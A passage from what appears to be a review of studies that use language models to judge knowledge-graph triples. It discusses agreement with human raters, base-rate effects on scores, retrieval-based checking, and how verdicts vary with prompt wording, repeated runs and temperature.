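Averaged over the 12 set-ups, the correlation was 0.39 for whole triples, 0.34 for objects and 0.19 for both subjects and relations, even though a single part might seem easier to judge than the whole. One reason may be that two people can agree about what is wrong with a triple and still give its parts different scores. In an example from the study, a sentence states that a set of decorative pictures is available in a larger size if the customer requests it. The extracted triple is (picture kit, available, larger size), and the judge gave it 5 for every part and 5 overall. Regino and colleagues present this as a case of high agreement,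 but the triple omits the condition, and a strict reader could reasonably mark it down. Such a reader might blame the relation or the object, or consider every part correct and the whole incomplete.

Reliable scores for the parts of a triple would show an editor what to fix. But when these judges gave the relation a low score, that was weak evidence that people would find fault with it.

Two other signs of quality in the study were also misleading. The smaller models' average scores were closer to the human average than the larger models' were, but their correlations for whole triples were lower (0.36 against 0.42). Averages can match even when a judge gives high and low scores to the wrong triples. The judges also justified their scores in up to 30 words, and DeepSeek R1, a much larger model, rated the justifications for clarity and for consistency with the scores. Every set-up averaged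 at least 4.2 out of 5 on both, but these ratings were not strongly related to the human scores.

### Why agreement ranges from weak to strong

| Judge and study | Text | Verdict | Human raters | Agreement with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, *SAC-KG* | Rice | Correct or not | 20 volunteers | Kappa above 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Acharya and colleagues | Climate science | Yes or no | Three annotators | Kappa 0.64–0.70 |
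| GPT-5, Pan and colleagues | Network manuals | Yes or no for each rule | Two authors | Kappa 0.72–0.80 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, *Beyond Chunk-Local Extraction* | Wikipedia and literature | Yes or no | Authors | Kappa 0.77–0.78 |
| Six models, Regino and colleagues | Online shopping | Whole triple, 1 to 5 | Ten people, apparently one per triple | Spearman 0.06–0.49 |

Agreement was weakest on the shopping sentences, even though climate papers and network manuals are harder for a layperson to read, so specialist text doesn't seem to explain the pattern. Specialist knowledge may matter less for judging faithfulness than for judging factual accuracy, because the judge is given the source text. It still matters somewhat, and Acharya and colleagues warn that a judge may reject a relation that only someone who knows the field would recognise in the text.

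The rating format probably explains more. Raters who answer yes or no only have to agree on whether a triple is acceptable. On a five-point scale, they also have to agree on how bad its faults are, and one rater may choose "few errors" where another chooses "correct". Most people would probably accept the picture-kit triple in a yes-or-no rating, but on the scale they could give it a 5, a 4 or perhaps a 3.

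The human scores in the shopping study were also bunched near the top, averaging 4.50 out of 5. Bunching lowers a correlation for the same reason that it lowers kappa. If a judge has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, its verdicts have a correlation of 0.80 with the truth when half the triples are correct, but only 0.61 when 91% are.

Ten people each scored a different set of 30 triples, so each triple had only one rater. A strict rater's 4 could therefore mean the same as a generous rater's 5. Without overlapping ratings, agreement between humans can't be calculated, so the highest correlation a judge could have achieved is unknown. Under the usual assumptions about random error in ratings, if two raters have a correlation of r with each other, even a judge that perfectly matched the average of a large panel would have a correlation of only √r with one of them. If r were 0.6, for example,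 the ceiling would be about 0.77. A correlation of 0.49 would still be mediocre, but less so than when compared with a perfect 1.

The choice of raters can also raise agreement. The two authors who checked the switch manuals agreed almost perfectly, partly because they were applying their own project's rules. Outsiders would probably have agreed less, both with each other and with GPT-5. When authors act as raters, their agreement with a judge shows that the judge applies the rules as they intended, which is useful if they will use the graph themselves. That agreement is weaker evidence that other readers would accept the same triples.

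Finally, the models used as judges in the shopping study, some with only 7 or 9 billion parameters, were much weaker than GPT-5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This may well be the largest cause of the gap. But none of these studies ran a strong model on the shopping sentences or a small one on the climate papers, so we can't separate the effect of the model from the effects of the scale and the raters.

### A judge trained for the task

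All the judges so far were general models following a prompt. Huang, Chen and their colleagues trained a model for this task and called the system GraphJudge. They started with LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model from 2023, and texts that already had matching graphs. They used the triples in each graph as correct examples and made incorrect ones by replacing a triple's object with another entity from the same graph. For example, (Ducks, defeated, Kings) might become (Ducks, defeated, Honda Center). They then trained the model to classify each triple as true or false according to its text.

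The researchers tested GraphJudge on 500 triples made in the same way. It was more than 90% accurate on REBEL-Sub and GenWiki, two collections based on Wikipedia. They describe GPT-4o's performance as poor, even with the source text in its prompt.

This doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4o was worse at checking a triple against a text. GraphJudge was trained on this kind of error, and random swaps are often much easier to spot than an extractor's real mistakes, such as writing "cured" when the text reports only a link to better results. The labels are also doubtful. The triples in REBEL-Sub come from Wikidata, and GenWiki pairs texts with graphs that share their content but don't necessarily match it line by line. Some of the "correct" triples may therefore not be in the text. A judge that followed its instructions would be marked wrong for rejecting them, while a trained judge could learn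 to accept them.

A more realistic test is what happens when the judge filters triples that a model has actually extracted. Huang and colleagues did this with triples from GPT-4o-mini and scored the remaining graph from 0 to 1 for how closely it matched a reference graph in meaning:

| Filter | REBEL-Sub | SCIERC (scientific abstracts) |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | 0.420 | 0.717 |
| LLaMA-2-7B without the training | 0.451 | 0.670 |
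| GraphJudge | 0.580 | 0.728 |

On the scientific abstracts, using untrained LLaMA-2-7B as the judge made the graph worse than using no judge, so adding a judge doesn't always help. This result doesn't apply to GPT-4 or current models. Training the judge helped a great deal on REBEL-Sub, but on the abstracts the trained judge scored only 0.011 higher than no judge. The abstracts provided 350 training texts, compared with almost 46,000 for REBEL-Sub.

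A version trained on REBEL-Sub scored 0.743 on the abstracts, slightly better than the version trained on abstracts, though it did slightly worse on two measures that compare wording. Training on general text therefore seems to carry over to a specialist field, which would help people who have no labelled triples of their own. But all these scores measure similarity to reference graphs, not agreement with people who had read the texts, and Huang and colleagues themselves question the quality of those graphs.

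## Judging whether a triple is true

A judge of factual accuracy receives a triple but no passage to check it against. To assess (Anaheim Ducks, team plays sport, football), it must either rely on what it learned in training or search for evidence. A model's memory is weakest on obscure subjects and includes nothing after training, so it may well name last season's coach. A search can also go wrong, since looking up the team's original name, the Mighty Ducks, may return pages about the 1992 film of the same name.

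The date matters too, because a triple about a coach can be true one season and false the next. *BLADE* (2026), a study of methods for predicting missing triples, gives its judges a date and asks whether the evidence supports the triple as of that date. Without a date, a judge's answer can be counted as wrong because it reflects information more recent than the graph.

### KGValidator and other early tests of GPT-4

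Boylan and colleagues designed KGValidator so that the same model could judge triples from its own knowledge or from evidence. A program inserts the subject, relation and object into a fixed prompt, which includes instructions to consider synonyms, disputes and recent changes. The model then fills in a form with a reason and a verdict of true, false or "Not enough information to say".

Evidence can come from the user's documents, Wikidata or a web search. The program splits this material into chunks and adds to the prompt those closest in meaning to the triple. For Wikidata, it searches for the subject's name and takes the top result, which could be a different entity with the same name. If the search finds nothing, the model answers from memory, and the form also includes an instruction to use common sense when the evidence is too thin. A verdict recorded as based on Wikidata may therefore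 be partly a guess.

Boylan and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 (gpt-3.5-turbo-0125) and GPT-4 (gpt-4-0125-preview) on 150 triples from each of five benchmarks. About half of the triples were true. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts:

| Benchmark | GPT-3.5, memory | GPT-3.5, Wikidata and web | GPT-4, memory | GPT-4, Wikidata and web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15K-237N (general facts) | 63 | 82 | 81 | 83 |
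| Wiki27K (general facts) | 71 | 81 | 86 | 89 |
| CoDeX-S (general facts) | 54 | 91 | 85 | 89 |
| WN18RR (relations between words) | 58 | 76 | 95 | 94 |
| UMLS (medical concepts) | 50 | 50 | 59 | 57 |

Relying only on its memory, GPT-3.5 accepted almost every triple. Its scores on CoDeX-S imply that it rejected only about 12% of the false triples, while GPT-4 rejected nearly 90%. Evidence raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on CoDeX-S by 37 points, to slightly above GPT-4's. The two sources of evidence together raised GPT-4's accuracy by at most four points, or about six triples out of 150.

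Some of GPT-3.5's gain may be circular, because CoDeX-S and Wiki27K both come from Wikidata, and a judge with access to Wikidata can sometimes look up the answer. But GPT-4 accepted fewer of the true triples in FB15K-237N when it was given material from Wikipedia and Wikidata (59%) than when it worked from memory (72%). It may have rejected facts it could have confirmed from memory because the retrieved chunks didn't mention them.

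GPT-4's best accuracy on UMLS, a medical benchmark, was 64%, and nothing helped much. One of its true triples is (age_group, performs, social_behavior), and a web page is unlikely to explain what the makers of the medical classification meant by "performs".

A model's written reasons don't always match its verdicts. Boylan and colleagues also tried Llama-2-70B-chat, which accepted nearly every triple, including one stating that the magician Ricky Jay was female. Part of the reason it gave was that he generally identifies as male.

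Two other studies from 2024 tested GPT-4 on questions that depend less on memory. Allen and Groth gave it descriptions of a class and a thing and asked whether the thing belonged to the class. GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning before answering. They used 39 classes, with 20 members of each and up to 20 non-members from a broader class, so the non-members were often fairly similar to the members. The answers from GPT-4 (gpt-4-0125-preview) matched Wikidata for 83% of the pairs and CaLiGraph for 90%. Of the six other models, gemma-7b-it did best on Wikidata, with 73%, and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct-v0.1 did best on CaLiGraph, with 89%.

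In this test, "non-member" meant only that the graph didn't list something as a member. The review attributed 34 of GPT-4's 213 apparent errors to memberships missing from the graph. Any benchmark that treats absent facts as false will mark a judge wrong for correctly accepting a fact the graph lacks.

Tsaneva, Vasic and Sabou (2024), in *LLM-driven Ontology Evaluation*, tested ChatGPT-4 on ontology restrictions, which are rules about what the members of a class may or must have. For example, a spicy pizza must have at least one spicy topping. If someone writes "only spicy toppings" instead, a spicy pizza can't have cheese. The test used 30 rules from a well-known example ontology about pizza, half of them faulty, and presented each rule in three formats.

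ChatGPT-4 gave the right answer in 92.2% of the 90 cases, almost the same as individual human contributors (92.6%). But a majority vote among the humans was right every time, while a vote across ChatGPT-4's answers in the three formats was right for 29 of the 30 rules. ChatGPT-4 detected every missing restriction, but when a rule used the wrong kind of restriction, it correctly named the fault in only 73% of cases. Tsaneva and colleagues point out that the pizza rules require no specialist knowledge, so the task mostly tests logic. ChatGPT-4 also rated itself an expert on every question of a self-assessment, but it scored as intermediate on the qualification test when the rules were in a single format.

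About half of the items in each of the three studies were false or faulty. In most real graphs, false triples are a small minority and much harder to find, so GPT-4 may be a less capable checker than these results suggest.

### FactCheck and four ways of asking

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation* (Shami, Marchesin and Silvello, 2026) presents FactCheck, a benchmark of 13,530 triples from three existing collections. One of these, FactBench, has 2,800 triples, 54% of them true, and its makers produced the false ones by altering true ones. The other two are human-labeled samples from DBpedia and YAGO, large graphs built mainly from Wikipedia. The DBpedia sample has 9,344 triples, 85% of them true, and the YAGO sample has 1,386, 99% of them true.

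The judges were GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o, and four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Shami and colleagues asked each of them in four ways:

- **Direct question:** the model decides from memory whether the triple is true.
- **Guidelines:** the prompt adds instructions about the answer, and the program asks again if the model doesn't follow them.
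- **Guidelines with examples:** the prompt also includes a few triples with correct verdicts.
- **Retrieval:** the model sees extracts from web pages.

For retrieval, Gemma 2 9B rewrote each triple as a sentence and generated up to ten questions about it. The program sent the sentence and the three most relevant questions to Google, collected the pages, and gave the judge extracts from the ten most relevant documents. It excluded pages that came from the graph's own source, such as Wikipedia for DBpedia, which avoided the circularity in the KGValidator tests.

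The results are F1 scores, calculated separately for true and false triples. The score for false triples is the harmonic mean of the judge's specificity and the share of its rejections that are correct, so it is low if either is low.

| Collection and method | GPT-4o mini, true triples | Open models, true triples | GPT-4o mini, false triples | Open models, false triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench, direct question | 0.52 | 0.55–0.75 | 0.72 | 0.71–0.74 |
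| FactBench, retrieval | 0.91 | 0.83–0.91 | 0.90 | 0.80–0.89 |
| DBpedia, direct question | 0.56 | 0.63–0.85 | 0.31 | 0.29–0.36 |
| DBpedia, retrieval | 0.75 | 0.74–0.82 | 0.37 | 0.33–0.39 |
| YAGO, direct question | 0.48 | 0.42–0.82 | 0.02 | 0.01–0.02 |
| YAGO, retrieval | 0.89 | 0.91–0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02–0.03 |

When judging from memory, GPT-4o mini rejected so many true triples that it did worse on them than most of the open models. Guidelines and examples didn't fix this. With examples, its score for true triples in DBpedia fell to 0.36, which implies that it accepted fewer than a quarter of them. Examples did help Mistral 7B, whose score for true triples in FactBench rose from 0.68 with the direct question to 0.81.

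Retrieval made GPT-4o mini about as good as the best open model on FactBench, but all five models remained poor at finding DBpedia's false triples. Shami and colleagues suggest that DBpedia's variety makes searching harder, since the sample has 1,092 relations and FactBench has 10. As with the random swaps in the test of GraphJudge, FactBench's altered facts may also be easier to spot than the real mistakes in DBpedia.

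A majority vote among the four open models gave steadier results but didn't consistently beat the best single model. With retrieval, the vote scored 0.39 for false triples in DBpedia, the same as Qwen2.5 7B alone. The models often made the same mistakes, so voting corrected few of them.

Retrieval is also slow. The open models took about two or three seconds per triple with retrieved text, but only a fraction of a second when asked directly. These times don't include collecting the web pages, which Shami and colleagues did in advance at about six minutes per triple. Collecting pages for all 13,530 triples one after another would take about eight weeks.

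### Why the score for false triples in YAGO is about 0.02

Suppose a graph has 1,000 triples and 10 of them are false. A judge with a specificity of 80% and a sensitivity of 90% rejects 8 of the false triples, but also 99 of the 990 true ones. Only 8 of its 107 rejections are correct, or about 7.5%, so an editor who reviews them will find about 12 true triples for every false one. The judge's F1 score for false triples is 0.14, although the judge would do fairly well on a benchmark where half of the triples were false.

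The YAGO sample is slightly more lopsided, with 11 false triples and 1,375 true ones, and the judges were much worse than the one in this example. Segala (2024), in *Large Language Models as Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimators*, a master's thesis, put the direct question to the same four open models. The reported precision and recall make it possible to work out the counts:

| Judge | False triples rejected, of 11 | True triples rejected, of 1,375 | Share of rejections that are right |
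|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10 | 1,006 | 1.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4 | 412 | 1.0% |
| Tossing a coin | 5 or 6 | about 688 | 0.8% |

All three have an F1 score of about 0.02 for false triples on YAGO, mainly because true triples outnumber false ones by 125 to 1, so even a modest rate of wrong rejections produces far more wrong rejections than right ones. Shami and colleagues attribute the low scores to a strong tendency to accept triples, but that can't explain the score of Qwen2.5 7B, which rejected 73% of the true triples and all but one of the false ones.

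The score can also stay the same when a judge's behaviour changes a lot. GPT-4o mini scored 0.02 on false triples both when Shami and colleagues asked it directly and when they added retrieval. Its results imply that it rejected about 940 true triples and at least 8 of the 11 false ones when asked directly, but only about 270 true triples and about 3 false ones with retrieval. Retrieval clearly made it better at judging true triples, but with only 11 false ones it is hard to tell whether it became worse at catching errors. A few mistakes by the crowd workers who labelled the sample could also change the result.

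### Estimating the accuracy of a whole graph

Someone who only wants to know what share of a graph is true might not mind errors on individual triples. The obvious estimate is the share of triples the judge accepts. Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello (2026) tested this estimate in *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation* with four open models, which answered from memory after seeing six examples.

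The triples that a judge accepts are a mixture of true ones that it accepts correctly and false ones that it accepts by mistake. If μ is the graph's true accuracy, the judge's estimate is therefore:

$$\hat{\mu} = \mu \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\mu) \times (1-\text{specificity})$$

In the DBpedia sample, 85% of the triples were true (μ = 0.85). DeepSeek-V3-0324 accepted 52% of the true triples (its sensitivity) and rejected 82% of the false ones (its specificity). Out of every 1,000 triples, it accepted 442 of the 850 true ones and 27 of the 150 false ones, or 469 in total. Its estimate of the graph's accuracy was therefore 47% instead of 85%.

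The other models also underestimated DBpedia's accuracy, and all four underestimated NELL's. NELL is a graph that a program built by reading the web, and the sample from it consists of facts about sport. The FactBench collection here has mostly false triples, a different mix from the one in FactCheck.

| Judge | NELL (91% true) | DBpedia (85% true) | FactBench (28% true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R (08-2024) | 84% | 57% | 35% |
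| DeepSeek-V3 | 78% | 47% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 72% | 36% |
| Mistral Nemo | 68% | 48% | 18% |

Llama 3.1 8B's estimate for NELL was only three points too low because its errors mostly cancelled out. Out of every 1,000 triples, it wrongly accepted about 51 and wrongly rejected about 82. Its specificity was 0.43, which means that it accepted more than half of the false triples. Mistral Nemo caught 78% of NELL's false triples, the most of the four models, but gave the worst estimate because it also rejected 28% of the true ones.

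Errors can even cancel out completely, so an accurate estimate of the share of true triples is no evidence that a judge can tell true triples from false ones. Suppose a judge reads 1,000 triples, of which 910 are true, and rejects 90 true ones while accepting all 90 false ones. It accepts 910 triples, so its estimate of 91% is exactly right, although every rejection is wrong.

Whether the judge's errors cancel out also depends on the graph. If the same judge were applied to a graph in which only half of the triples were true, it would accept about 95% of them. Such a judge can also mislead people who compare graphs, because a 10-point rise in true accuracy changes the estimate by 10 × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) points. For DeepSeek-V3 on DBpedia, that is 3.4 points, so a large improvement would look like a small one. For the judge in the example, the estimate would fall by one point.

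Anyone who has measured the judge's sensitivity and specificity can rearrange the formula to correct the estimate, but those rates differ between graphs. DeepSeek-V3's sensitivity was 0.82 on NELL and 0.52 on DBpedia. Its specificity was 0.94 on FactBench's artificial errors but only 0.65 on the real errors in NELL, so a test with artificial errors would have greatly overstated its ability to catch real ones.

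Marchesin and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, a larger commercial model. It did about as well as Llama 3.1 8B on NELL and as DeepSeek-V3 on DBpedia, and only slightly better than the open models on FactBench. They conclude that a larger model doesn't guarantee a reliable estimate, and they use the models' verdicts only to help choose which triples people should check. These results are good evidence against using GPT-4o's memory as a direct measure of a graph's accuracy. They are weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which the study didn't test, and little evidence about judges that can look things up.

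### Judges that search the web

Judging a triple against retrieved text is close to judging faithfulness, except that the text may be irrelevant, incomplete or wrong. The prompt in *Beyond Questions* (2026), a study of what language models know, therefore lets the judge answer that the retrieved passages support the triple, contradict it or leave the matter open. The judge must choose the last answer if the passages conflict. This is stricter than KGValidator, which lets the model fall back on common sense.

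Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, used a judge with web search to check GPTKB 2.0, a graph of 38.4 million triples that GPT-5.1 produced from memory. The triples have no source text, so faithfulness to a source doesn't apply. Having GPT-5.1 check them from memory would be of limited use, because it might repeat its own mistakes.

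The judge received a triple and a short description of its subject, searched the web for evidence, and then chose one of four labels. "Plausible" meant that the triple was consistent with the web sources but none of them stated it directly, and "implausible" meant that it was inconsistent with them. "False" was for triples that the sources contradicted. Hu and colleagues don't name the model behind their main result, but they also compared three named judges, apparently without the descriptions:

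| Judge | True | Plausible | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, 200 triples | 94.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Unnamed model with web search, 1,000 triples | 92.8% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with web search | 76.2% | 19.2% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 83.9% | 11.7% | 1.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout with fixed search queries | 79.9% | 0% | 19.9% |

The unnamed model's estimate of the share of true triples was within two percentage points of the human rater's, far closer than most of the memory-based estimates for NELL and DBpedia. It was also within the range of human opinion. The human rater was one of the paper's authors. A second author labelled 100 of the same triples, agreed with the first on 90 and judged 90% of them to be true.

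But these are only totals, and Hu and colleagues don't report the judge's sensitivity, its specificity or its agreement with the humans on individual triples. The judge called 5 of 1,000 triples false, while the human called 4 of 200 false, a rate of 20 in 1,000. Four triples are too few to prove a difference, but the judge may have been choosing "plausible" for some false triples because it couldn't find a page that contradicted them. Contradictions are often hard to find because few web pages state that something isn't so.

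Llama 4 Scout seems to have made the opposite mistake. It never chose "plausible" and called a fifth of the triples false, so it was probably treating a lack of evidence as proof that a triple was false. Hu and colleagues conclude that judges need to write their own search queries, as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did. They may be right, but Llama 4 Scout differed from those judges in both model and search method, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

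The description of the subject may also have a large effect. A triple giving "Munich" a release date of 2005 is true of the film but makes no sense for the city, and a judge without a description may search for the wrong one. However, GPT-5.1 wrote both the descriptions and the triples, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions could bias the judge. If GPT-5.1 had invented a person and their career, the description would make the triple seem more credible. The unnamed model, which had the descriptions, labeled 92.8% of the triples true, compared with 76% to 84% for the three judges that apparently did not have them. It isn't clear how much of that gap is due to better searches, to bias and to the choice of model.

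With retrieval, the judge therefore relies less on its training data and more on the sources it retrieves. This should help most with recent events and facts that are easy to look up. It may help less with obscure subjects, which GPTKB 2.0 has many of. In a sample of 1,000 of its entities, 36.8% had no entry in Wikidata.

*BLADE* is cautious when the evidence is thin. In its main test, three judges must all reach the same verdict, each with a stated confidence of at least 0.8 and a citation to the evidence. If they disagree, *BLADE* doesn't use a fourth model to break the tie, because that would hide the uncertainty. The verdicts that meet these conditions should be more reliable, but the triples left without a verdict are likely to include many of the obscure facts that most needed checking.

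## How much verdicts change with the prompt, the run and the model version

A judge can change its verdict on a triple even if the triple and the evidence stay the same. It might accept (Anaheim Ducks, team plays sport, ice hockey) one day and reject it the next because of chance variation, an edited prompt or a new model version. Running the same prompt twice measures the chance variation. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning measures the effect of wording, after subtracting the changes that occur between identical runs. Giving the old and new models the same triples and prompt measures the effect of the new model.

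### Inside a judging prompt

FinReflectKG-EvalBench, which Dimino and colleagues released in October 2025, is a benchmark for triples extracted from company annual reports. The judge in this version was Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The prompt has a slot for the quality in question, such as faithfulness, and most of its lines target a known weakness of model judges:

| Instruction | Problem it targets |
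|---|---|
| Return 1 if the triple meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't | Vague answers that are hard to add up |
| When uncertain, return 0 | Leniency towards doubtful triples |
| Add nothing beyond the text | Accepting "ice hockey" because the model already knows the team |
| Ignore where a sentence stands in the text | Giving some facts more weight because of their place in the passage |
| Ignore the length of the triple | Favouring longer, more detailed triples |
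| Give the verdict first, then a reason of up to 15 words | Long reasoning that drifts away from the question |
| Add a warning that names any error | Rejections that give an editor nothing to act on |
| Follow the worked examples | Different readings of the criterion |

Telling a judge to return 0 when uncertain can make its estimate of a graph's quality less accurate. Suppose that 91% of a graph's triples are correct, and that the rule raises the judge's specificity from 60% to 80% but lowers its sensitivity from 95% to 90%. The judge now catches more errors, but the share of triples it accepts falls from 90% to 84%, further from the true 91%.

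The prompt tells the judge to ignore order and length. Checking whether it does would require rearranging the sentences of the source text to see if the verdicts change, or running the prompt without those instructions. Dimino and colleagues report neither test. The prompt also asks for a list of verdicts, which suggests that the judge received several triples at once, but it has no instruction about the order of the triples.

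Some of the worked examples conflict. For a text about a deal that OpenAI signed with Microsoft in Texas, the triple (OpenAI, Signed, in Texas) counts as off-topic in the relevance examples but belongs to a set that earns the top mark in the coverage examples. An extractor that left out Texas to score well on relevance could therefore lose marks for coverage. In another example, a triple is rejected as imprecise because it gives the deal's value as $2 billion instead of $1 billion, but that triple is specific and should be faulted for being unfaithful to the text.

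The paper does not compare its judge with human raters, although its abstract calls such judging methods a "reliable and cost-efficient alternative to human annotation". Its results are the judge's scores for three extraction methods, and an unreliable judge could have produced similar scores. The best evidence on how Qwen3-32B behaves as a judge comes from studies that used other prompts.

### Running the same prompt again

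In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open models decide whether a summary is consistent with its article, a task close to judging faithfulness. Each model judged the same summaries three times with the same prompt and with sampling on, so its choice of words was partly random. The researchers also tried a majority vote over the three runs and a run with sampling off. Accuracy here is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, measured against human labels.

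| Judge | Krippendorff's alpha between runs | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

If a judge labeled half of the summaries inconsistent, two runs would disagree on about 11% of them at an alpha of 0.79 and about 34% at an alpha of 0.33. That is a lot of disagreement for a yes-or-no question about a text the judge is given.

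Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning sampling off hurts accuracy, but the loss compared with a single sampled run was only 0.2 to 0.7 points, about the size of the ordinary variation between runs. Turning it off seems to make a judge more repeatable without otherwise making it better or worse. A majority vote over three runs improved accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points, at three times the cost. Voting can remove only random errors, so it won't help if a judge misreads a relation every time.

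### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee the same answer

A language model writes text one small piece at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next piece. The temperature setting controls how much chance affects the choice. At temperature 0, which Dimino and colleagues used, the model always picks the most probable piece, so in principle the same prompt should always produce the same reply.

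Rounding can change a verdict from one run to the next, because the order in which a computer adds numbers can affect the rounded total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004 from left to right, it rounds away the small numbers and gets 1.00. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.008, then 1.01. A company's servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the sums. This rarely matters, but if a model gives "1" a probability of 50.001% and "0" a probability of 49.999%, a rounding difference can reverse the verdict. A model that reasons at length before answering makes many more of these close choices, and one different word near the start can lead to a different conclusion.

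In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), GPT-4o mini changed 2.8% of repeated side-by-side verdicts and GPT-4.1 mini changed 7.9%, even at temperature 0. Yagubyan suggests that rounding and batching are the likely reasons. The order of the candidates apparently varied between those runs too, which may explain some of the changes.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, provide better evidence on single-item verdicts. They asked 25 judges, all but one at temperature 0, whether each of 250 statements was factually correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B repeated every verdict, and Qwen3-32B repeated 99.6% of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the judge of triples in *Beyond Chunk-Local Extraction*, repeated only 92%. Some of its replies were unreadable, which may explain part of the gap.

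How the statements are sent to the judge may also affect how often it repeats its verdicts. When Bellibatlu and colleagues sent them to Haiku in batches of fifty through an agent program, it repeated 91% of its verdicts instead of 100%. The program also did not expose the temperature setting, so batching may not be the cause. Still, anyone who plans to judge triples in batches should measure repeatability that way too.

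Run-to-run changes matter most when the systems being compared are close in quality. In *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o score answers from ten models at four temperatures. On one benchmark, the models' average scores ranged from 3.03 to 8.66, and no model changed rank. On another, they ranged only from 6.60 to 8.62, and GPT-4o's own answers ranked fourth at temperature 0, sixth at 0.3 and second at 0.7. If each setting had only one run, as seems likely, these changes could be due to chance rather than temperature. Two knowledge-graph extractors with similar scores could swap ranks in the same way.

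### Rewording the prompt

Bellibatlu and colleagues also asked about each statement in two wordings, such as whether it was "factually correct" and whether it was "accurate". Qwen3-32B gave different verdicts to the two wordings for 4.8% of the statements, compared with 0.4% when the wording stayed the same. Across 24 judges, rewording lowered agreement by an average of 5.7 percentage points more than repeating the same prompt did. The loss ranged from about 1 point for Gemma 4 31B to 14 points for Magistral Small.

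The judges worked from memory, without a source text, so this test is closer to judging factual accuracy than faithfulness. It also included no OpenAI model.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and four other judges with five wordings of each prompt. In the task most like judging faithfulness, the judges scored from 1 to 5 how well an answer followed from the evidence provided. Agreement across the five wordings, measured with a version of kappa for more than two raters, ranged from 0.55 for GPT-4o to 0.90 for Kimi-K2.5. When the judges repeated the same prompt, agreement averaged 0.89. This kind of kappa normally counts a 4 and a 5 as a complete disagreement, so many of GPT-4o's changes in score may have been small.

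In Subasic and colleagues' table, kappa averages 0.40 over all tasks and 0.69 for answers judged against evidence. Their summary, which describes a fall in kappa from 0.89 to 0.24, is too pessimistic for this kind of task.

Rewording could also change which model ranked first. Subasic and colleagues had one judge, which they don't name, score answers from four models. When it judged whether answers to questions about short texts were correct, positions in the ranking changed in 43% of the comparisons between wordings, and GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third. The ranking never changed for one set of everyday conversations. Each ranking was based on only 100 answers, so models of similar quality could easily swap places.

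Such tests depend on the wordings meaning the same thing. People in the *Prompt Lottery* study rated the wordings' equivalence at 76 out of 100 on average, so some of the changed scores may reflect real differences in meaning. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because one prompt had reversed the meaning of the answers, which made the judges look less stable than they were. They did not have the wordings in the new version independently checked.

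*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) avoids much of this problem by making only small edits to the prompt (a typo, a line break or a synonym). It treats a fully rewritten prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own test. On that view, GPT-4o's 0.55 doesn't show that any one of the five prompts was unreliable. Either way, results obtained with one prompt don't automatically apply to an edited version, even if the edit looks harmless.

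Another response is to use several wordings and combine the results. On three datasets with human scores, Subasic and colleagues found that scores from the usual prompt correlated with the human ones at 0.42, 0.47 and 0.49. Averaging over five wordings raised these correlations to 0.54, 0.55 and 0.54. They didn't run one wording five times, so repetition alone may account for some of the gain. They got still higher correlations by counting only the items on which more than half of the wordings agreed, but this leaves out the items that are hardest to judge.

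### The scale, the criteria, the examples and the reasons

Rewording the prompt seems to change yes-or-no verdicts less than it changes scores. When Bellibatlu and colleagues' judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 points, about three times the drop for the yes-or-no question about facts. Merging the scores into two groups, 4–5 and 1–3, reduced the drop to 7.4 points, so most of the extra instability came from having five answers to choose from.

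*Prompt Lottery* also reports low kappas for yes-or-no questions. For questions about dialogue, such as whether a reply was understandable, GPT-4o's ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. But kappa can be low even when verdicts rarely change, if nearly every item gets the same answer. On yes-or-no tasks, the usual wording gave the same verdict as the majority of wordings 94.7% of the time. That is fairly reassuring for a graph's average score but less so for finding errors, because if only 5% of the triples are wrong, a change in 5% of the verdicts could affect most of the wrong ones.

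Leaving out the scoring criteria appears to reduce GPT-4o's agreement with human raters more than moving them does. Xian and colleagues built nine prompts for GPT-4o from four parts: the task, a description of the data, the scoring criteria and the output format. Five prompts contained all four parts in full, in different orders, and their Kendall correlations with human ratings were within about 0.03 of one another. Removing the criteria from the best of these prompts lowered the correlation by 0.07. Shorter prompts also produced more high scores, so a team that trims its prompt to save money may see its scores rise even if its graph hasn't changed. No single order was best for all the models whose answers GPT-4o scored.

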